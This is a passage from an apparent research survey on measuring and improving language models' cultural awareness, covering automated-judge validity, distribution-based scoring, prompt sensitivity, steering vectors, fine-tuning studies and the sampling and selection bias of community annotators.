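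Five automated judges, including GPT-5.5, then scored the same stories with the same instructions. Their scores correlated strongly with the representatives' scores for the Luo stories (0.82 to 0.89) and the Hausa stories (0.67 to 0.80). The correlations were weaker for Kikuyu (0.50 to 0.64) and Xichangana (0.39 to 0.51). They were weakest for Xhosa (0.26 to 0.40), where none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The Xhosa representatives agreed with one another about as well as the Luo representatives did, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the Xhosa result.

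A judge can also rank stories fairly well but score them too high or too low overall. The representatives gave the Xichangana stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. Two judges scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. A constant error matters less when a researcher compares a model before and after training, because it affects both scores equally. A weak correlation with the representatives' scores is more serious, because the judge may then give the worse answer a higher score.

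The Luo and Xhosa results suggest that researchers need to check an automated judge against people in each community separately. This applies to CARE too, which used an automated judge to score the answers on all three cultures. Community members' own scores also have limits. Each community had only a few representatives, all aged 18 to 44, and older people might have noticed other breaches of respect. The Xichangana representatives agreed that the stories were poor but differed over which were worse.

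### How a score can reward the wrong thing

Suppose 60% of a community would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no. One model always answers yes. Another answers yes 60% of the time and no the other 40%. A researcher scores each model by how often its answer matches that of a randomly chosen community member.

The first model matches 60% of the time. The second model, which reproduces the community's division, matches only 52% of the time, because both say yes in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and both say no in 16% (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). More generally, a model that says yes with probability $a$ matches with probability $0.4 + 0.2a$, so its score rises as it gives the majority's answer more often.

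A distribution-based measure compares the whole spread of answers instead. One such measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let $p_i$ be the share of the community that gives answer $i$, $q_i$ the share of the model's replies that give it, and $m_i$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{score} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

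The score is 1 when the two spreads are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. For the model that always says yes, $p$ is (0.6, 0.4), $q$ is (1, 0) and $m$ is (0.8, 0.2). The first sum is 0.151 and the second is 0.322. Half of their total is 0.236, and the square root of that is 0.486. This gives a score of 0.51, compared with 1 for the model that reproduces the split.

| Model | Matches a random member | One minus Jensen–Shannon distance |
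|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 60% | 0.51 |
| Yes 60%, no 40% | 52% | 1.00 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.91 |
| Always no | 40% | 0.37 |

The coin flip shows a weakness of the second measure. When a community is nearly evenly divided, a model with no information about it can score 0.91. Researchers therefore need questions with many different splits and a simple baseline for comparison. The measure also ignores the order of graded answers, so it treats "agree" and "strongly disagree" as equally far from "strongly agree". A single reply that explains both views gets no credit in either column, although users would often want one.

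Comparing whole distributions is fairly unusual. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies. Five of them compared models with people by plain accuracy, and four used a distance between distributions.

Libovický also tested whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. One version of Mistral 7B came about as close to the average American answers as one Western country does to another. But the pattern of correlations between its answers differed more from the American pattern (1.62) than any two countries' patterns in the comparison differed from each other (0.64 to 0.95). The model's closeness to the average American answers also depended on sampling. When it always chose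 the most likely next word instead, its average difference from the Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

### Getting the average right and the groups wrong

A model can match a community's overall distribution of answers and still be wrong about who holds which view. Suppose half the community is young and half is old, and 80% of the young answer yes to a question but only 40% of the old do, so 60% answer yes overall. A model that answers yes 60% of the time whatever the person's age matches the overall split exactly, and so does a model that swaps the two groups' views.

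da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, built a score to catch both faults. It has three parts, each from 0 to 1. Accuracy is how close a model comes to each group's spread of answers. Adaptability is whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount, and structure is whether the same pairs of groups are relatively alike or different. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a zero on any part makes the whole score zero.

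One study tested models on four World Values Survey questions, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. It divided respondents into up to 687 groups by combining country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of asking, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. The high accuracy meant little, because a baseline that gave every group the survey's average spread of answers was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 combinations.

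The researchers then made German and Mexican versions of six models through supervised fine-tuning on survey questions, paraphrases of those questions, and answers taken from national survey results. If training on a community's answers made a model more representative, the score should have risen. The German versions scored higher than the originals in 21 of 48 comparisons and lower in 23, with an average change of −0.024. The Mexican versions scored higher in 19 and lower in 23, with an average change of −0.014.

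Within Mexico, the Mexican versions moved 0.038 closer to the average spread of Mexican answers, while their fidelity score fell by 0.010. A researcher who measured only closeness to the average would have reported a success. Median adaptability fell from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany. This is not very surprising, since training on one national answer per question gives a model no information about how Mexicans differ from one another. The experiment used survey averages and English prompts, so training on answers that many contributors wrote in their own language could produce different results.

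### How much depends on the wording

Survey-based tests also assume that a model has stable views to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put 180 opinion questions to each model and changed only the presentation. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114.

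The models were no more consistent in a more realistic task. Khan and colleagues had them choose between versions of the same job application letter, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before their rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Prompting models to answer as people from a given country did not bring their answers close to those people's answers. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the distance probably comes from comparing a model's single answers, which are often away from the middle of the scale, with national averages, which sit near it.

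Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding from *Utility Engineering* (2025) that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o's choices showed a ranking when it was forced to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern across 24 models, which answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48% and 100% of the time when questions about their stated preferences allowed those answers.

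Later studies qualify these results more than they rebut them. Nguyen and Ahmad found that the noise in a model's answers from random sampling and rewording was larger than the differences between models for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, but the models still generally leaned towards self-expression values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording, while their decisions in concrete scenarios hardly changed.

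The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices that stand for opposite values. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed the model's role, the topic, the language or the amount of randomness, but the models stayed in much the same order. This supports comparing models with one another more than comparing them with a country, since no people took the test. The researchers also kept the options in a fixed order. The second option was the one that counted towards a model's score in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look consistently secular and emancipated.

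A researcher comparing a model before and after training can reduce the effect of wording and order by asking each question in several wordings and orders. If the gain after training is smaller than the shifts caused by wording, it is weak evidence that the model has changed.

### Testing a model on its own teachers

CARE avoids some of these problems because its questions ask for free-text answers. But Guo and colleagues drew the test questions from the same collection as the training questions. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese selected or wrote the questions for the whole collection and rated the answers. If both Arab contributors happened to prefer formal replies, training would make the model more formal, and this would count as greater awareness of Arab culture on a test marked against their preferences.

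Something like this has happened in other datasets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions, mostly written by a few prolific workers. On a science quiz called OpenBookQA, they held back all the questions by five writers and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy on the held-back questions was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than in a test with a random mix of writers. In the other two collections, accuracy fell in only about half the cases. When the researchers moved a few of a held-back writer's questions into the training data for OpenBookQA and one other collection, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not simply harder. The researchers recommend that different people write the training and test questions.

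To check their ratings, Guo and colleagues had nine additional people, only one of them Arab, each rate the answers to 75 questions. The new ratings agreed closely with the original ones (0.84 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, treats such agreement as evidence of a shared answer. The agreement rules out purely personal taste, but the ratings could still reflect a taste that people of similar background share. The native speakers who wrote the new questions on norms and everyday life were students living abroad.

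Better evidence comes from tests that other people wrote. The models tuned on CARE also improved on two of these: BLEnD, which covers everyday life, and INCLUDE, which contains general knowledge and professional exam questions. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come only from imitating a few raters. But outside tests contain mistakes too. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD asks what people in northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving and how they celebrate Halloween, although people there celebrate neither holiday.

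## Can a small set of community answers change what a model learned from everything else?

The CARE dataset has 3,490 questions, while the pretraining text of a large model runs to trillions of words. Researchers disagree about what such a small addition can do. Some think a model has already learned most of the cultural knowledge it needs, and gives an American answer because nothing in the prompt or its later training points it elsewhere. If so, developers only have to steer it, by rewording the prompt, tuning it on a few examples or adjusting its internal activity. Others think much of the knowledge was missing from the training data or too rare for the model to learn. In that case steering can't bring it out, and developers have to add it, which usually takes far more text and money.

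### Evidence that the knowledge is already there

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had learned the fact but did not use it until the prompt named the country.

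They measured this gap with questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Many asked which of two options, one American and one local, was more likely, such as two first names. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the question was in English and began "I live in Turkey" than when it was in Turkish without that sentence. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 points for the 27-billion version. Adding a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed much of the gap.

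This is an easy test of knowledge, because a model told that the user lives in Turkey only needs to recognise that George is not a Turkish name. But naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike, and an automated judge rated them more stereotypical.

Researchers can avoid some of this by steering the model from the inside. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. Researchers average these lists over texts connected with the target culture, then subtract the average for comparison texts. The result is a steering vector, $v$. While the model writes an answer, they add a multiple of it:

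$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If it is too large, the model stops writing fluently.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built such vectors for 22 countries from only about 200 statements per country. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They compared steered answers to prompts that didn't name the country with unsteered answers to prompts that began "I am from [country]". For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, two automated judges agreed that the steered answer was more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The rest were ties.

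The averages combine very different results for different countries. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt it won five and lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt had 13 wins and five losses. The choice of countries favours steering. Khanuja and colleagues kept only countries with at least 500 entries in an existing collection of cultural statements, which left none in sub-Saharan Africa. Their results therefore come from countries that are well documented on the web, which a model is most likely to have unused knowledge about.

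A model may also seem ignorant of a culture because it is weak in the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two problems with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and roughly 80 models. They put each question in English and in the local language. Some questions were about local culture and others needed no local knowledge. They estimated a model's ability, $\theta$, in each condition and calculated

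$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{culture, local}} - \theta_{\text{culture, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}).$$

The second bracket measures how much worse the model is in the local language generally. It averaged −0.79, which means that a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English had a 31% chance in the local language. After the subtraction, the gap favoured the local language in 98% of model and country combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor local-language answers often reflect weak language skill rather than missing cultural knowledge.

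However, the measure only compares how easily a model accesses cultural knowledge in two languages, after adjusting for its skill in each, so a model that knows very little about Nepal could still have a positive gap. The calculation also assumes that translating a question into English doesn't change its difficulty, which is doubtful for questions about local customs.

Five of the models had each had extra training in one language, and all five improved in general skill in that language. The knowledge gap was 0.32 to 0.44 above the average for general models for two Greek models and a Polish one, but 0.16 below it for a Persian and an Arabic model. Extra training in a language can add cultural knowledge, but developers can't assume that it will.

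### Six Indian models

India is a good place to test this because several organisations have adapted models for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with six global ones, including GPT-4o, on four tests: the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, 94 opinion questions, 66 multiple-choice questions on Indian and American customs, and etiquette scenarios from NormAd.

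They placed each model on the map and compared its distance from India with the distance between India and the United States. With an ordinary prompt, every Indian model was further from India than the United States was, even though the two countries are not close on the map. By this measure, an average American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any of the Indian models.

The finding depends on the test and the prompt. Under some other prompts, the answers of Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, were closer to India's than to those of the United States. So were the answers of Mistral 3.1, the French model that Sarvam-M is based on, and Mistral's were even closer. Part of the distance may also come from comparing a model's often extreme answers with a national average, a problem that Khan and colleagues' results raised.

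The 94 opinion questions come from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Agarwal and colleagues kept only questions on which Indians and Americans differ, with a similarity of 0.6 or less (one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance). They then calculated which country a model leaned towards:

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{sim}(\text{model, India}) - \text{sim}(\text{model, US})}{1 - \text{sim}(\text{India, US})}.$$

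A tilt of +1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. Sarvam-M's average similarity was 0.44 to India and 0.55 to the United States, while the two countries' similarity to each other was 0.48. These averages give a tilt of about −0.21. The researchers worked question by question and report a lean of 22% towards the United States. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, about 53% of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its answer on "very bad", the most common American choice.

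No model leaned significantly towards India with an ordinary prompt. But four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than American opinion was, so the headline claim that American opinion is the better proxy does not hold here. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which American opinion is a poor guide to Indian opinion. The four models may also have learned little about Indian opinion. One of them, Gajendra, had a similarity of 0.61 to both Indian and American opinion, which could happen if a model spread its answers over all the options.

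Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the models their developers had started from, so the test of customs shows how adaptation affected the models' knowledge.

| Original model | Indian version | Correct on Indian customs | Correct on American customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
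| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Sarvam-M's loss of two points amounts to about one question, since only 46 questions were Indian. Its loss on etiquette was much larger. When the prompt named only the country, it judged 35% of the Indian scenarios correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral. This test was even smaller, though, with 29 Indian scenarios.

To test whether this matters in use, the researchers asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for time off. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M with an instruction that the writer was Indian. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided ones than texts written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions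 were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, a common way to celebrate Independence Day in the United States. Telling the model that the writer was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions still used travel-brochure phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

This is strong evidence against the common method of training on machine-translated instructions, but it does not test community-written answers. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra had machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and used little original writing. A model trained on a translated answer about planning a wedding learns to describe an American wedding in Hindi. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in pretraining text is the deeper cause, but they did not test this by changing the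 text. Krutrim, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards the United States. A developer who can't afford pretraining should at least test the original model before using translated data, because a translated dataset may cost money and make the model worse.

### Selecting cultural data or labelling it

Sahu and colleagues take the second view in *The Culture Funnel*, subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". They base it on the fall in cultural content from 65% of their pretraining sample to 12% of the instruction collection and under 1% of the reasoning collection. The fall was not steady, since the preference collection had a larger cultural share than the instruction collection. Agreement between human annotators on the type of culture was also low, from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, where 1 is perfect.

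More mathematics and code explain only part of the fall. In arts and humanities alone, the cultural share was 88% in the pretraining sample and 49% in the instruction collection, although this compares whole documents with prompts. The data were also uneven between places, with only one African country among the 50 locations that came up most often in the pretraining sample's cultural content. India came first, which seems surprising given the Indian models' poor results, but the ranking probably overstates India's share of ordinary pretraining text. The researchers drew 10,000 documents from most languages regardless of how many people speak them, and India has many languages.

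They ran two experiments with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. For both, they translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million training examples. In the first, they further tuned the finished model on the 15% of examples with cultural labels. In the second, they trained the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on all the examples, with and without labels.

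| Test (score without the change) | Tuning on cultural examples only | Adding labels to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd, etiquette (70.8; 65.4) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD, everyday knowledge (32.8; 30.0) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ, stereotyping (67.0; 41.3) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| School mathematics (60.1; 55.1) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (53.5; 44.9) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Selecting cultural examples therefore barely improved the model's performance on etiquette and made it noticeably worse at mathematics. One likely reason for the decline is that a model trained on only one kind of material partly forgets the rest. The lack of cultural gain is less surprising given that the examples were translations of general English prompts that happened to mention something cultural, and nobody had chosen them to teach the customs of a particular place.

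Sahu and colleagues added labels to the end of a prompt and the start of its answer, giving the type of culture, the place, the language, the subject and the task. A question about Diwali sweets might carry labels for cultural knowledge and India. Users don't have to supply any labels, because the researchers removed all of them from half the prompts, and about half at random from each example, so that the model would learn to infer the missing ones.

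Labelling left the examples unchanged, so the eight-point gain on etiquette can't have come from extra facts about other countries. The labels probably helped the model recognise when an answer depends on the setting, and which setting applies. The small fall in everyday knowledge fits this explanation. The best result in *The Culture Funnel* therefore supports steering at least as much as it supports the view in the subtitle. Some of the gain may also have come from the subject and task labels, which the model received at the same time as the cultural ones.

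Labelling is attractive when money is short because a language model can do it and the developer keeps the existing data. But it requires training on the full collection again, and the experiment used only one small model. A team that can afford only a short round of tuning could mix general examples with its cultural ones to limit the forgetting, although Sahu and colleagues did not test this.

### Taking the expected stance and getting the facts right

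An Arabic study helps explain why steering works well on some tests and poorly on others. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 prompts on subjects where Arab and Western expectations differ, such as family, religion and modesty. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and had to explain each rating in writing.

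Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83, but raters gave them low scores for almost opposite reasons. Raters objected to a secular or Western framing in 28% of their explanations for Gemini's low scores, and to errors of fact or scripture in 6%. For Fanar, they objected to the framing in 6% and to errors in 29%. Fanar took the stance the raters expected but misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet.

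A one-sentence instruction to answer from Arab cultural norms raised Gemini's score to 4.57, well above every Arabic model's. The score comes from a model that the researchers trained on the human ratings. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.74 on models it had not seen. The raters rewarded answers that took the expected side, which is closer to endorsing a community's values than to being aware of them. Still, the result suggests that a model's stance is easy to change when it already has the facts. An instruction like this would not stop a model from misquoting scripture it has never learned properly.

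A model can also lose its stance easily. An ordinary instruction to answer clearly and objectively lowered the score of Allam-7B, another Arabic model, by 0.68. When Altinisik and colleagues replaced culturally aware instruction data with culture-neutral data, appropriateness fell for every base model they tried. It fell most for the Arabic one, so Arabic pretraining alone did not protect it. Small sets of community answers could help here, because a system prompt can be overwritten and a user in Cairo shouldn't need to write one.

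### Three sources of cultural data

Community members' writing contains details that survey questions don't cover, but it is slow to collect, and training on it does not always help. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports on fine-tuning with several Arabic datasets, including the PALM collection that Liang and colleagues also used. Only a test of idioms showed a reliable overall gain. Two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, got worse in most combinations of training data and test. They had higher scores before fine-tuning, and had probably already learned much of the material. This conflicts with CARE's conclusion that weaker models gain less.

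Ratings take less effort, but *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that they may not separate values from other qualities of an answer. CARE's single scores have the same problem.

Surveys can reach many countries quickly. CultureLLM, an early example from 2024, adapted models with culturally annotated instructions, according to *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026). CultureLLM used country-level results, so it left out differences between people in the same country. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from individual respondents instead. It used data from 92 countries that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. It took 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education, and used only questions about what people ought to do or value.

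For each person and each group of related questions, a language model received the person's profile and answers. It wrote a realistic dilemma and two short answers, one that fit the person's views and one that was plausible but didn't. A second step expanded both into the sort of reply an assistant would give. For someone who had put family well above work, the dilemma might be whether to move away for a promotion, with a preferred answer that advises staying near the parents. The dataset has about 500,000 such examples, all in English.

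The researchers then used DPO to make separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of values among managers. The distance between each model's answers and its target country's values fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the untuned model where the user came from reduced the distance by at most 6.3%. To check whether real survey answers mattered, the researchers made a second set of Indian training data from invented personas. With equal amounts of data, training on the persona set reduced the distance by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey set. Language models wrote both sets, so the larger reduction seems to come from the respondents' real views.

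They also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person saw pairs of answers and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The next table shows how likely they were to choose the PLURAL-trained model's answer. Community Alignment is a dataset of preferences from 3,500 real annotators in five countries.

| Comparison | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
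| With the untuned model | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% |
| With a model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | not tested |

Data that language models wrote from survey answers did at least as well in these comparisons as preferences collected directly from people. The test suited PLURAL, though, because its data concern values, while Community Alignment covers general conversation. The researchers chose the 36 prompts on which automated scores differed most. They asked participants which answer was typical, rather than which was useful or which they agreed with, so a stereotyped answer could win. The tuned models also kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries they were meant to represent, so some of the gain may have come from a shared shift away from American answers.

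For a small team that wants a model to reflect broad national values, survey data is probably the most practical of the three. The questions already exist, the samples are nationally representative, and anyone can download the dataset. Survey data would not help with funerals in Imo or how to refuse an aunt, because no survey question covers them.

Some developers train models on general instruction data in the local language, hoping that the models will also learn the culture. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultural (In)Competence* using stereotype detection, an unusually demanding cultural task. Each of their 728 test statements contained a stereotype that people recognise somewhere, and a model had to judge whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise it. They tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary questions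 and answers in English, Dutch or Chinese.

Most models improved after fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's score for Dutch stereotypes rose from 0.208 to 0.310 after fine-tuning on a Dutch version of a 10,000-item dataset. Adding more data did not consistently raise scores. Llama scored 0.371 on Dutch stereotypes before fine-tuning, 0.355 after 10,000 examples, 0.391 after 200,000 and 0.381 after 400,000.

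The models probably had not learned much about Dutch culture. GPT-4 had recreated the 10,000-item dataset in Dutch from an English original. Llama, an American model, also improved, from 0.272 to as much as 0.401, when the researchers trained it on English data and tested it on American stereotypes, where it should have needed the least help. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that further training may have weakened the models' safety training, which had made them too ready to call any offensive statement a recognised stereotype. A developer who saw only the higher scores could pay for local data and get a model that is less cautious but knows no more about the Netherlands.

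### Cheaper ways to supply facts

When the facts really are missing, the thorough remedy is more pretraining. *Jais 2* (2026) continued pretraining an Arabic model on specialised Arabic collections and machine-written text. Half of this material came from the original pretraining data, a usual precaution against forgetting. It then added tuning data on subjects such as poetry and dream interpretation. Few communities could pay for this or find enough text.

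Translation can make up for part of the shortage. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), models trained on machine-translated text and then on a smaller amount of original Indonesian or Tamil predicted original text at least as well as models trained only on that same amount of original text. But models pretrained on original text were 3 to 11 points better at detecting toxic language in Indonesian than models pretrained on translations, which can teach grammar and vocabulary but are a poor guide to what Indonesians find insulting.

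The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged and put the relevant facts in the prompt. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), this raised the similarity of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the reference answers from 32.6% to 36.0% on an Indonesian test and from 29.9% to 33.5% on an Arab one. Smaller and less-trained models generally benefited most. Those facts came from a language model, but a community could write its own list and correct it without retraining the model. The software would still have to pick the right entry for a user in Lagos who asks about a wedding and never mentions culture.

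## Whose answers are used, and in what sense do they represent their community?

Usually only a few people for each community write such a list of facts, or write or rate the answers in a training set, and most of them are young and educated. This matters little for a question about hospital gifts, but a lot for one about how much a person owes a cousin.

### Who the contributors are

The CARE, Aya and PRISM datasets relied on different kinds of contributors. Guo and colleagues used in-house annotators for CARE. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long volunteer project open to anyone fluent in a language. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

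| | CARE | Aya | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 9 initial raters, 9 more to check the ratings | 2,997 registered volunteers | 1,500 paid participants |
| Origin or residence | Chinese, Arab and Japanese | Living in 119 countries | Born in 75 countries, living in 38 |
| Language | Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic or Japanese | Fluent speakers; 65 languages in the final dataset | Fluent English speakers; 99% of the text is in English |
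| Education | University students (Chinese and Arabic), graduates (Japanese) | No qualifications needed | More educated than the general population |
| Pay | $18 an hour for the Chinese and Arabic annotators | None, apart from thank-you gifts | £9 an hour |

The Japanese annotators for CARE were working graduates with experience abroad. CARE also depends on Aya's volunteers, because Guo and colleagues took many of their questions from Aya. They had to discard most of what they found there. In Arabic, only 457 of 14,210 examples were about culture.

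Few people worked on some of Aya's languages, although its total makes it look like the broadest of the three. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples, and Zulu and Sindhi had a single volunteer each. Singh and colleagues warn that one person's opinions or priorities may dominate a language's examples. They add that the French examples could include a lot about the food and history of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

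More than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were aged 18 to 35, and 68% were men. Fluency was the only requirement, so contributors didn't have to be native speakers. Of the 130 people who contributed in English, 95 spoke it as a second language. At first, volunteers could log in only through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

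PRISM has the most careful sampling, but only for two countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, the only countries where Prolific offered samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies and balanced each by gender where they could. The whole sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Its regional labels can also mislead. Because 94% of the "Middle East" participants were from Israel, a developer using that group's answers would mostly learn what English-speaking Israelis prefer.

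Smaller projects often rely on whoever is nearby. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) describes a test of Portuguese culture for which nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions and answers and a separate team checked them. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether automated judges can spot cultural errors, sensibly required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the relevant country, but it also required good English. Nine of the ten Korean annotators were women and eight were under 25, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men.

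Some contributors come from outside the community they cover. For *CulturALL* (2026), a test of models' competence across languages and cultures, Chinese nationals covered Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. The one who covered Japanese had studied the language for ten years but had lived among its speakers for only one year. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), three native speakers of Palestinian Arabic worked on the Emirati dialect. All three lived in the United Arab Emirates, and annotators who worked on another country's dialect had lived in that country for 13 to 24 years. Someone who has lived in the Emirates that long may know Emirati speech very well, but it is less clear whether they should also decide what counts as a good Emirati answer about marriage.

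A dataset can cover a language without representing the people who speak it. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 242 multilingual datasets, found that the most common way to build them is still to translate English material. Datasets that native-speaker communities built from scratch were far more likely to reflect local norms and knowledge, but they covered the fewest languages.

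### Sampling error and selection bias

A small group can misrepresent a community by chance. Suppose 70% of a community would answer yes to a question and 30% no, and a developer picks two raters at random. Both raters would say yes 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and they would disagree 42% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), both would say no, and the developer would see unanimous support for the minority view.

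This is sampling error, and more raters reduce it. If a share $p$ of the community would say yes, the share of yes answers among $n$ randomly chosen raters typically misses $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a 70–30 split, that is 32 percentage points for two raters and under 5 points for 100.

Selection bias is a different problem, which arises when the people a developer can recruit differ from the rest of the community in ways that affect their answers. Suppose most of the community would say yes, but the developer recruits only students who have lived abroad, and only 40% of them would say yes. The next table shows how often most of the raters would say yes.

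| Number of raters | Chosen at random from the community | Chosen at random from students who have lived abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Adding more raters of the same kind makes the result worse. With five students, the developer has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the community's majority view, but with 101, the developer will almost certainly get the wrong answer, and the larger sample will make it look statistically reliable.

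An experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows both problems in real data. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from PRISM's representative samples, let each group pick the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose less well for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better than mixed groups for the whole sample but worse for everyone who wasn't white, a harm that an overall average would have hidden. The participants chose between models, not answers about a culture, but a developer who picks raters faces much the same risk.

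Agreement between raters doesn't solve the problem either. Two random members of the 70–30 community agree 58% of the time. If 95% of the students would say no, two students would agree more than 90% of the time, nearly always on the view that most of the community rejects. Narrow recruitment can raise agreement, so the close agreement between CARE's two sets of raters doesn't show that they were typical of their communities.

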